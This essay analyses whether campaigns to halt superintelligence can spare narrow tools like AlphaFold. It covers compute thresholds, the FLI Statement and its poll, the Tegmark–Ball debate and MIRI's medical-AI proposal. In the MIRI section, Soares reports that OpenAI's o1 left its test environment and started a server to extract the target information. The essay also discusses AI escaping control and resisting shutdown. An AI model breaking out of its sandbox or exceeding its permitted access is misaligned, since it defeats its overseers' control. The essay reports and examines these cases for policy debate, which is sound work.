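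Parts of this scenario already exist. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security non-profit NTI, describes researchers who give high-level instructions to coding agents such as Claude Code, which write, run and debug the code that operates biological design tools. Aguirre does allow tools to work together, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what the whole is doing. When an agent runs AlphaFold, the combination fails this test because of the agent. It is less clear whether AlphaFold's developer would be liable if the agent caused harm. Under Aguirre's proposal, liability would fall on all parties responsible for the product, and a court might count the supplier of a component among them. Aguirre doesn't discuss this case. If courts read the rule broadly, the makers of harmless tools would have to worry about which agents use them.

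### Working through the footnote

In the footnote on computation, Aguirre repeats the 2024 edition's comparison, that AlphaFold used 1/100,000 as many operations as GPT-4. By his figure for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. His cap on training is 10<sup>27</sup>, about five million times as many.

The true figure for AlphaFold 2 is probably closer to 10<sup>22</sup>. Aguirre's figure would fit RoseTTAFold, a similar open-source program, which used at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives such estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction for the best-documented systems and about thirty for the most speculative. The error hardly matters here, because even at 10<sup>22</sup> AlphaFold would be 100,000 times below the cap.

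But GPT-4 is also below the cap, by a factor of fifty. It would also fit under the computation safe harbour if lawmakers set that at 10<sup>26</sup>. Aguirre acknowledges that no model trained by March 2025 exceeded the cap. According to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the first model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations was xAI's Grok-3, released a month before the essay. Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Of Aguirre's fixed thresholds for training, only the one at 10<sup>25</sup>, above which developers would have to report their computation to a regulator, falls between AlphaFold and GPT-4.

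Aguirre's other cap, which limits a system's speed to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, separates the two kinds of AI somewhat better. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations in all, so a laboratory would have to finish the whole batch within a hundredth of a second to reach the cap. According to Aguirre, OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations on each puzzle in a well-known reasoning test. To solve the puzzles as fast as a person, it would have had to run at about the cap. A chatbot that writes text at human speed needs only 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so thousands of copies could run within the cap.

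Both caps would become less restrictive over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models followed the same trend, one that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in about two and a half years, putting it under the highest possible safe harbour. After about eight years, a developer could train the equivalent of GPT-4 with the computation that AlphaFold 2 used, so no limit on computation could block that model and still allow AlphaFold 2. Aguirre concedes that at such a rate a limit would not be useful for long, and he wants an international agency to be able to lower it.

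Aguirre's counting rules could also affect tools, because his training total includes the computation that produced the training data. AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own predictions, so its total would perhaps double, which is harmless. But if a developer trained a future tool on data from a very large general model, the tool's total would include that model's total. The developer could still claim that the tool was narrow and passive, but the tool would exceed the cap if the general model had.

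Aguirre doesn't expect the caps alone to separate narrow systems from general ones. In the podcast he calls computation a "blunt instrument", and he treats the cap as a backstop against superintelligence, with liability and standards covering everything below it. So the footnote does not show that a regulator can tell tools from agents by counting operations. To tell them apart, Aguirre relies on officials and auditors to apply the words "narrow" and "passive" well, and AlphaFold 2 is the easiest case they could face.

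### Narrow but not harmless

Two of Aguirre's footnotes complicate the scheme. In one, he writes that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, which are two of the properties that qualify a system for a safe harbour. Such a system won't take over a laboratory, but a person can still use its answers to make something dangerous.

The caveat applies more to AlphaFold's close relatives than to AlphaFold itself. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to new purposes, such as predicting whether a change to one amino acid will disrupt a human protein. Other biological models use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how easily it will spread. These are a small part of the field, but Epoch AI singles them out as a biosecurity concern. It also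 reports that fewer than 3% of the biological models in its data have any safeguards against misuse, though AlphaFold 3 and other leading systems tend to have more.

Limits on computation are poorly suited to models of this kind, which are cheap to train. Training RoseTTAFold would have cost about $10,000 in 2023, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* concludes that restricting access to chips is unlikely to work for many such systems. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, compared with a general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. AlphaFold 2 would have been at about a tenth of the lower threshold, while one Chinese protein model had used six times that threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) doubts that the approach suits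 specialised tools, because they need roughly a hundred times less computation than general models and rules based on computation would therefore cover a large number of developers.

Campaigners who promise that tools like AlphaFold will continue after a halt would therefore need additional rules for biology, based on what a model can do. Those rules might restrict AlphaFold only lightly but place strict limits on related models. Campaigners therefore can't promise that all narrow AI will be free to continue.

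In the other footnote, Aguirre warns that pushing a system very hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others. AlphaFold looks like a counterexample, since it grew more accurate and broader without becoming more autonomous. But Aguirre's main worry is that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that no one can easily turn into an agent. AlphaFold's history doesn't bear on this because AlphaFold isn't general.

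The worry is serious for general assistants. Aguirre notes that developers can turn language models into agents by adding software around them, and he estimates a 90% chance that known techniques of this sort will bring AI agency up to human level. His definition of "passive" excludes any system that would act on its own after modest modification, so a capable chatbot would probably not qualify. He suggests training models that plan badly, or building pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, but both ideas would make the assistants less useful. His promise of Tool AI depends heavily on assistants, which AlphaFold can't illustrate and which are the hardest part to keep safe.

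### "(Almost) everything humanity wants"

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AI, and that by forgoing superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarises the essay similarly on the campaign's website, Keep the Future Human, saying that people are building AGI because they expect enormous benefits, but they can have those benefits without it.

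Aguirre carries over much of the argument from the 2024 edition. He says that existing general models can already do a great deal, that some of the most capable systems are narrow, that developers can build others in between, and that human experts can do the rest. Physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, he argues, because "we have those". He adds that doctors and biologists want powerful tools and will use them well.

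AlphaFold supports the claim about narrow systems, and it fits the one about experts, since biologists adopted it in very large numbers. How far the example extends depends on Aguirre's view, stated early in the essay, that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Protein structure prediction had an excellent score, the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. Choosing which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease has no such score, or at least none that anyone can compute before a clinical trial ends. A narrow system might still help with parts of the choice, but somebody has to divide the problem into parts that have scores, and that may be most of the work.

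Aguirre came close to conceding this in the podcast. He said that narrow AI is basically a solved problem where there is a good measure of success, but that building a general system may be the way to get some particular abilities, such as writing poetry. AlphaFold, by contrast, would be "really hard to get out of a language model", he said, and he called himself a "super fan" of narrow AI for scientific discovery. He proposed starting from a problem and asking what sort of AI it needs, whereas companies now build the most general system they can and then look for uses.

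That is a sensible rule for engineers, and AlphaFold is a good example of it. But the rule leaves the coverage claim open, because some problems may call for a general agent. Aguirre himself imagines AGI in a research hospital reading every new paper, suggesting diagnoses, designing treatments, managing clinical trials and scheduling staff. AlphaFold does none of these. Separate tools could probably do most of them, with people connecting the work, but AlphaFold doesn't show how well that would work.

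### The price of waiting

Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to war or the collapse of society, and that people equipped with AI tools should try to solve the problem first. He also repeats that humanity can later pursue any benefit that needs AGI, and says that almost everyone will still get the reward.

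He also sorts the things people hope to get from superintelligence. Cures, the reversal of ageing and fusion power would do little harm, so delaying them is mostly a loss. He thinks others, such as designer organisms and molecular manufacturing, would be very hard to manage if they arrived suddenly, so delaying them may be an advantage. The loss from waiting is therefore largely medical, and it is a pity that the essay gives it only a few sentences.

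About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent or postpone nearly all of these deaths. Tens of thousands of scientists work on the leading diseases. If AI could do everything they do, it might provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them, working faster and better. A cure that would otherwise have come in the next century might then arrive within a few years. On this view, each year of waiting means deaths on the scale of a world war. Over two decades, the total is about 1.1 billion deaths, so "almost everyone" overstates how many people would still be alive to benefit.

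The disagreement depends on two quantities. Let *p* be the amount by which a year's wait lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody, and *f* the share of that year's deaths that superintelligence would prevent and tools would not. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, waiting saves more lives than it loses if *p* × 8.2 billion is greater than *f* × 55 million, or roughly *p* > 0.007 × *f*. If *f* is 1, a year's wait has to remove at least 0.7 percentage points of risk, and a twenty-year wait about 13 points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 5% should therefore reject a twenty-year wait, while someone who puts it at 50% may well accept one. Counting future generations would favour waiting much more strongly, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while delay would do them little harm.

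AlphaFold affects this calculation through *f*. The more narrow tools can do for medicine, the fewer deaths are due to the absence of superintelligence. If tools could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, the twenty-year wait would need to remove only about 7 points of risk. A halt would not have stopped AlphaFold, which counters the cruder objection that a halt would stop medical AI altogether. But this does not address the objection that agents would find cures much faster than biologists with tools, and one very good tool hardly settles how large *f* is.

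Other replies also reduce *f*. Researchers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within weeks, but trials and manufacturing took most of 2020, so adding researchers would not have sped up the process proportionally. This point is fair but limited, because many capable agents could also plan trials and run supply chains, and a cure that came a century early would be well worth even ten years of trials. Another reply is that many people die of curable diseases because they are poor, and superintelligence would not necessarily change who gets treated. Drug regulators also accept delay for safety by requiring tests before a drug is sold, though those tests have an end date.

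Aguirre sets no end date for the wait, but an international agency could raise the limit on computation once that was safe. His example of sufficient evidence is provable safety guarantees. Mathematicians can already prove things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones, perhaps eventually for AI systems themselves. He calls this a very ambitious programme. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. If the proofs take longer than the caps last, somebody may build the dangerous system anyway, and the people who died during the wait will have lost their chance at a cure only to postpone that system. The wait is worth most if researchers use it to work out how to control general systems, and AlphaFold can't help them do that because nobody has ever had to control it.

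## October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence and its promise of AI tools

Aguirre had used computation caps, licensing tiers and five exemptions to separate tools from agents. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, where he is executive director, asked the public to sign the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes its demand in one sentence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

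In a note above the demand, the institute acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but says many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within a decade. It lists the dangers, from human obsolescence in the economy to extinction. The note does not mention AlphaFold or any other specific tool.

That "may" makes the promise weaker than Aguirre's. The institute says tools might bring great benefits, but it does not claim here that they would bring most of what people want, or that a prohibition would sacrifice little. Of the four claims, the note depends only on separation, the claim that governments can stop superintelligence and leave tools alone because companies are building the two side by side. The Statement's wording does not cover AlphaFold, which beats everybody at one cognitive task, because it concerns AI that significantly outperforms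 all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, including those of eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at Google DeepMind, the company that makes AlphaFold. Later counts differ. The Statement's own website showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's web page *Artificial Intelligence* gave 134,015 in October 2026, the same number as in June, so it isn't a running total. The safest estimate is that between 70,000 and 135,000 people have signed.

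### The press release

Chase Hardin of the institute wrote the press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's website now dates it to March 2026, but Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, already had the signatories' comments on launch day. According to Hardin, the signatories want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond" and don't want to slow AI down.

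AlphaFold would have been the obvious example for health, since people control it and it solves one specific problem. Hardin gives no example for any of the fields and leaves several things open, including who decides whether a tool is controllable, by what test, and whether a tool has to be narrow. The words "specific problems" suggest that it does, but a good AI tutor has to answer a child's questions in any subject, which takes a general system. Someone thinking of AlphaFold and someone thinking of a chatbot could both sign the statement while agreeing to rather different policies.

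Hardin also defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Under Hardin's definition, a model that beats every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks but is mediocre at the rest is a superintelligence that governments should prohibit, while under the Statement's it is still permitted. AlphaFold is far from meeting either definition, but general scientific assistants could well meet Hardin's and not the Statement's.

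Some signatories went well beyond the Statement, which said only that AI tools "may" bring benefits. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Harari argued that controllable tools would realise AI's benefits more reliably and safely, and Moore asked for the rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that there is no need for superintelligence "to get the most from what AI has to offer mankind". The AI researcher Mary-Anne Williams wrote in Asia Times that medical breakthroughs, scientific discovery and personalised education do not require an uncontrollable superintelligence. All four made the coverage claim, and most also made the cost claim. None of them named AlphaFold or offered other evidence that tools would be enough.

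Two of the best-known AI researchers who signed argued differently. Yoshua Bengio wrote that frontier AI systems (the most advanced general models) could unlock solutions to major global challenges, and that the world should work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell described the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that may cause human extinction. Their case rests on the risk, so it would hold even if AI tools delivered little. Hardin quotes no comment from Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed.

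### Tegmark on AlphaFold

Max Tegmark did more than any other signatory to bring AlphaFold into the argument by name, though he didn't always mention it. In an interview five days after the launch, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that most people want AI tools that "by definition" we can control, and his examples were curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents. Under this definition, nobody can object that a tool might get out of control, because a system that did so would not have been a tool. But the definition doesn't help a regulator judge a particular system, or show that a cure for cancer will come from a system that meets it.

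In November, Tegmark spoke at Web Summit in Lisbon, where he had called AGI unnecessary a year earlier. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-written summary of the talk, he described intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy as three "superpowers", which match Aguirre's three properties. He said controllable tools, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, have one or two of them, while systems with all three could replace people entirely. He argued that AI does not need all three to save lives in hospitals and on roads, or to transform drug discovery and materials science.

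Neither example is general, but an AI that provides the personalised education he also promised would have to be. By his count, a capable chatbot already has two of the superpowers and lacks only one that would make it the prohibited kind of AI, while AlphaFold lacks two.

Tegmark was most explicit in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, late in 2025. Liron Shapira hosted it on the podcast Doom Debates, and the transcript appears in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark said that many of AI's great benefits are not particularly risky. He called AlphaFold "an absolutely superhuman tool for folding proteins, great for drug discovery", and said he believed autonomous vehicles could soon save over a million lives a year. For such tools he was content with the traditional approach, in which companies sell a product, courts make them pay for the harm it does,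 and rules follow from experience. He wanted a different approach only for things like superintelligence, where one mistake is too many. He said that if the world could build superintelligence safely in 20 years, it would do much better to live with controllable tools until then.

Tegmark makes all four claims in that one answer, but AlphaFold does not support them equally. Calling it "superhuman" makes the possibility claim, which is true. It is also believable that courts could handle AlphaFold's harms with no licence needed in advance, which supports separation. Tegmark's only support for the claim that 20 years with tools would be no great loss was AlphaFold, a forecast about cars, and a general expectation of higher productivity. AlphaFold is weaker evidence for this claim because, although predicting protein structures is great for drug discovery, people still have to discover the drugs.

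Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, signed the Statement and introduced the debate. He mentioned his own enthusiasm for "AI doctors" alongside Tegmark's for AlphaFold, as if the two technologies were much the same. A doctor has to deal with any patient who comes in, remember earlier visits and decide what to do next. An AI that did this well would be much closer to an agent than AlphaFold is.

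### What the poll asked

The institute published a poll with the Statement. The communications firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

The interviewers first described "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Their examples included doing original research from start to finish without human guidance. They then described "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. After each description, they told respondents that the technology was controversial, and that proponents expected benefits while critics warned of risks. Respondents then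 rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible risks as reasons not to, and said how development should proceed.

Of respondents, 64% wanted Superhuman AI never to be developed, or wanted developers to wait until they had confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled. Another 16% took an ambiguous position, and 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. According to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

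In the press release, Hardin says the 64% support waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable. But almost half of them, 30% of all respondents, said that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 34% of respondents chose something like the Statement's own position, a prohibition that can end.

Tegmark inverted the 5% and announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This is defensible if a race means going as fast as possible, but the 95% include people who weren't sure and roughly 11% who would have let companies carry on as usual. The summary of the Web Summit talk gave the figure a different meaning, saying that 95% of Americans favour AI tools that solve problems over superintelligence that could make humanity obsolete. Bryson Gillette reports no question that offered this choice, described a narrow tool or mentioned AlphaFold.

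The interviewers asked about curing diseases as a possible benefit of Expert-level AI, which they described as autonomous and general. It was the most popular of the seven benefits listed, and 83% called it a good reason to develop the technology. But 57% wanted Expert-level AI never developed, or not until developers had shown that it was safe. Since the two figures add up to 140%, at least 40% of respondents must have held both views.

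These people are the natural audience for the AlphaFold argument, and a pollster could have tested it on them. One version of the question could say that narrow tools would bring most of the cures without the danger, and another that cures would take 20 years longer without autonomous AI. The answers might well differ a lot. The poll shows that Americans are wary of advanced AI, but not that they prefer tools or how long they would wait for a cure. No opinion poll could show whether tools can produce one.

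In the press release, Aguirre wrote that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, and that the institute had asked the public whether the companies' plans were acceptable and got a clear no. The poll is the source for the second claim but not the first. A later poll of 1,004 likely voters accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute and many other groups endorsed that March. In that poll, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and respondents preferred human control to speed by eight to one. They were still choosing how fast to go, and didn't have to give up one kind of AI for another.

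### Dean Ball's objections

Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, attacked the Statement on social media as soon as it came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had signed it, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, which amounts to denying the separation claim altogether.

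Krishnan's label is wrong about AlphaFold and about most AI now in use. Mowshowitz pointed out that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence in the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. That is a good reply to Krishnan, but it gets weaker every year as general models get closer to whatever line the law draws.

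In the debate, Ball objected that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence. He imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, has compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years, and is better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it to exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared, and he argued that most definitions of superintelligence would cover it. In practice, he thought, the government would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because GPT-7 sounded too frightening.

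Such a ban would still allow AlphaFold, but this doesn't address Ball's worry about losing a general system that might do a century's science in a decade. To address it, Tegmark would have to support the coverage claim by showing that AlphaFold and its successors could make most of the same progress.

Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need a definition of superintelligence. Drug regulators never banned "medicines that cause babies to be born without arms", the harm that thalidomide did. They ask companies to measure side effects and persuade independent experts that the benefits are greater. An AI regulator could likewise list outcomes that society won't accept, such as a system teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. A company would then have to show that its product won't cause them. Translation software would face almost no requirements, while nobody could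 yet show this for a superintelligence, so only the race to build one would slow noticeably.

This approach would protect AlphaFold much better than a definition would. Google DeepMind could easily show that a program that outputs atomic coordinates will not overthrow anyone. But in the same answer, Tegmark said that state-of-the-art AI for protein or DNA synthesis should obviously get more scrutiny. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, so it might stay in a class that gets little scrutiny. AI that designs new proteins probably wouldn't, although it is the kind of tool campaigners want more of. Some of the most useful scientific tools would therefore need permission too, and how quickly they arrived would depend on how the regulator worked.

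Ball was pessimistic about that. He argued that a regulator with power over general AI would not limit itself to preventing catastrophes. Industries and unions that stood to lose from a new model could use the regulator to block it over jobs, even if no sensible person thought the model would take over the world. He also pointed to drug regulators, who test treatments on large groups on the old assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone. Many cancers turn out to need treatment made for one patient, but the approval system is proving hard to change. Tegmark accepted that the process could get very political, but he preferred it to having no binding rules. He offered to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the AI system won't overthrow the US government.

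Tegmark's licensing scheme is also not quite what the signatories asked for. Under the scheme, a company can go ahead once it has convinced a panel of independent experts, whose approval provides neither the broad scientific consensus nor the strong public buy-in that the Statement requires. Ball remarked in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark regarded the Statement's vagueness as deliberate. On social media he had compared it to child labour, which he said people rightly wanted to ban before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". In his view, public agreement comes first and gives experts a reason to work out the details. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

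That answer seems right for tools. A factory inspector can check a worker's age, but it is much harder to check whether a general model is still a tool, because that depends on what it can do, what software surrounds it and how much people let it decide.

Ball also objected to the promise that the prohibition could end. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for superintelligence never to be built. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and that if only an approved group may do so, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. In the debate, Tegmark came closest to an answer when he made a comparison with biology, where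 scientists study dangerous germs in special laboratories and get approval beforehand.

Ball also brought up AlphaFold. In early 2024 he had opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI because he doubted that the models of the day would lead to anything that could help make a bioweapon. He changed his mind after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He explained that such a model can reason about biology and use tools like AlphaFold, and that he could see a clear path from there to somebody synthesising a virus. He still thought the chance was low, but it had risen enough for him to support a narrower bill a year later.

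Tegmark had just cited AlphaFold as a low-risk tool, and Ball cited it as something that makes a general model more dangerous. Both were right, because AlphaFold does nothing until it is given a sequence, and a general model can now supply one. General models can do this well below the level of superintelligence, so the Statement would not prevent it. Ball's remedy was to leave the models mostly alone and put the controls where software meets the physical world, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. That would protect AlphaFold at least as well as a prohibition on superintelligence would, and it would also protect the general models.

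Shapira thought the real disagreement was about probabilities. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation, while Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 0.01% "or something like that". Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Whether AlphaFold matters to the decision depends on how large the risk is. If a 20-year wait removed the whole risk, then on Tegmark's figure it would save, on average, over 7 billion of the people now alive. That far exceeds the 1.1 billion deaths expected during the wait, so waiting is worth it even if tools cure nothing. On Ball's figure it would save about 820,000, so waiting is worth it only if fewer than one in 1,300 of those deaths are ones that superintelligence would have prevented and tools would not. No plausible successor to AlphaFold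 would change either man's mind. It could change the mind of somebody who puts the risk at 5%, for whom the wait is worth it only if that share is below about 37%.

### The 2026 declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the demand for a prohibition, with both conditions. It also promises tools, now "trustworthy and controllable", that will help create unprecedented health and prosperity. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Aguirre all endorsed it. It names no tool either, but it is more specific about what "controllable" means. It requires powerful systems to have an off-switch and prohibits developers from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also requires independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, unless people can obviously control them.

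AlphaFold meets all of these requirements without any effort from Google DeepMind. It is less clear whether it meets another one, that people should be able to understand AI systems as well as guide and override them. Biologists can judge which of AlphaFold's predictions to trust, but nobody can follow how the network arrives at them. So AlphaFold, the campaigners' standard example of a good tool, meets the requirement if understanding a system means knowing when to rely on it, but not if it means knowing why the system gave its answer. Lawmakers would have to choose the looser meaning to keep AlphaFold, and the companies that make general agents would then ask for it too.

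## 2025: allied proposals that draw the line in a different place

The groups that want superintelligence stopped agree that biologists should keep AlphaFold, but they disagree about what else people could safely build on the same pattern. An AI that reasons about all of medicine would be much more useful than AlphaFold, and one that answers questions about anything would be more useful still. But each step away from AlphaFold gives up some of what makes it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a team led by Yoshua Bengio and the British campaign group ControlAI would set the limit at different points.

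### An AI that knows only medicine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, is the charity that Karnofsky declined to recommend in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. MIRI acknowledges that a halt would mean giving up large benefits. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Greenberg (2026), in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, that a superintelligence people could properly steer would bring abundance on a scale that is impossible without one. He wants a halt anyway, because nobody knows how to steer a superintelligence.

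MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* is about how much the world could gain from AI before it becomes dangerous. MIRI imagines that governments have closed every advanced AI project except one international centre, which would stop at the first warning sign. The organisation thinks governments should close the centre too, but it wasn't willing to call such a project impossible, so it described how it would attempt one.

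MIRI's proposal would begin by controlling what the AI learns. Medical papers also mention the wider world, and their style reveals something about the people who wrote them. MIRI would therefore have an AI too weak to be dangerous read the papers and translate the medical facts into a special-purpose language. The centre would train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about human psychology or how to reprogram itself.

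AlphaFold's training archive, the Protein Data Bank, already looks much like this. MIRI's plan amounts to building a similar archive for all of medicine, with a weak AI doing the clerical work. Some of medicine would be hard to translate. Patients drop out of trials, hide symptoms and respond to placebos, so an AI with no knowledge of psychology would probably misjudge many clinical results.

MIRI then says the plan can't go on for ever, because some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so an AI that keeps improving at medicine will "eventually get generally smarter". Medical facts depend on how the rest of the world works, and beyond some point the AI can improve only by reasoning about that too. If the centre made it too large and too capable, it would probably develop goals of its own, even though its data contained nothing about goals.

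Other subjects would bring that point closer. MIRI's guesses include programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology and the prediction of individual people. It also lists game theory, which an AI could use to reason about conflicts, and decision theory, which it could use to reason about its own goals. Language models pick up all of these at once because they learn from nearly everything people write. MIRI thinks of each new ability as a burden on safety, some heavier than others. Medicine is a fairly light one, so a careful centre might get cures for cancer and many diseases of old age before any warning sign appeared.

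The signs MIRI has in mind are the sort that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, already showed routinely. MIRI would abandon the project at the first one. It objects to the usual practice in AI companies, where developers try one fix after another until the problem is no longer visible and then carry on, even though the cause may remain.

In the end MIRI argues against its own plan. It would trust at most about ten people to run the project, and it thinks most other ways of running it would kill everyone if the AI became powerful enough. It also doubts that governments should take its word for who the right people are.

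None of this is a reason to worry about AlphaFold, because protein structure prediction has a natural limit. At CASP14, AlphaFold's errors on most of the proteins were already about as small as those in the experiments, so learning about anything else would have improved those predictions little. Medicine has no such limit, and the campaigners' promise that tools will cure diseases depends on systems well beyond AlphaFold.

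The weak point in MIRI's reasoning is that nobody knows how good at medicine an AI has to be before it starts thinking about the people who could switch it off. If AI reaches that point only long after it can cure cancer, narrow tools could do most of what Aguirre hopes for, and MIRI concedes that this is possible. Soares offered something like evidence on Jim Rutt's podcast, in the episode *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. OpenAI had trained its o1 model on many math problems and then tested it on computer security. In one test, somebody forgot to start the server that o1 was supposed to break into. The model got out of the test environment and started the server itself, with a command that made it hand over the information o1 was meant to steal. Soares thinks the math problems had taught o1 to look for shortcuts and keep trying, and that these habits carried over to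 the security test.

That is good evidence that problem-solving habits carry over from one subject to another. But o1 was also trained on a vast amount of text about computers, which MIRI would exclude from a medical AI's training. The test doesn't show whether a model trained only on filtered medical facts would do anything similar.

### AlphaFold as a warning

Soares also discussed AlphaFold, but he drew a different lesson from it than Tegmark did. In the 2000s Yudkowsky had described how a superintelligence might escape human control, partly by designing proteins. Critics objected that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. They cited proofs that finding a protein's best fold is NP-hard, which roughly means that the computing time can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Yudkowsky's side answered that nature doesn't solve that problem either. A protein settles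 into a shape that is stable enough but not always the best, and in prion diseases the shape is harmful. A program only has to predict the shape the protein takes, which AlphaFold later did very well (in 2020, though Soares gives the date as 2016 or 2018).

Soares treats AlphaFold as a reason to distrust anyone who says a task is beyond AI, while Tegmark uses it to show how much people can gain without superintelligence. Both can be right, but Soares's lesson is awkward for the campaigners, because anyone who relies on a system being too limited to do harm is also guessing what it can't do.

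Rutt suggested that if a system far short of superintelligence could solve protein folding, another might solve alignment, the problem of giving a superintelligence goals that people would want it to have. Soares answered that folding is "a very crisp problem", with many solved cases and answers that a laboratory can check. Nobody has a collection of solved alignment problems, and people could accept a wrong solution and discover the mistake only when it killed them. If Soares is right, nobody can build an AlphaFold for alignment, the problem that researchers most need to solve during a halt.

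He was a little more hopeful about medicine. A cancer cure might be "easy enough", he said, but a cure for ageing would need an AI that worked out much more biochemistry than people now understand and did difficult engineering, probably with much less human direction. This is a guess, but he wants a halt and so had reason to say that tools are enough.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty based on MIRI's position. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit the computation used in training and the research that makes training more efficient.

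Developers could train any system with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations without asking permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they would have to open their code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10<sup>24</sup>, they could not train without an exemption. That ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and a little below the training compute that near-frontier models needed in 2025.

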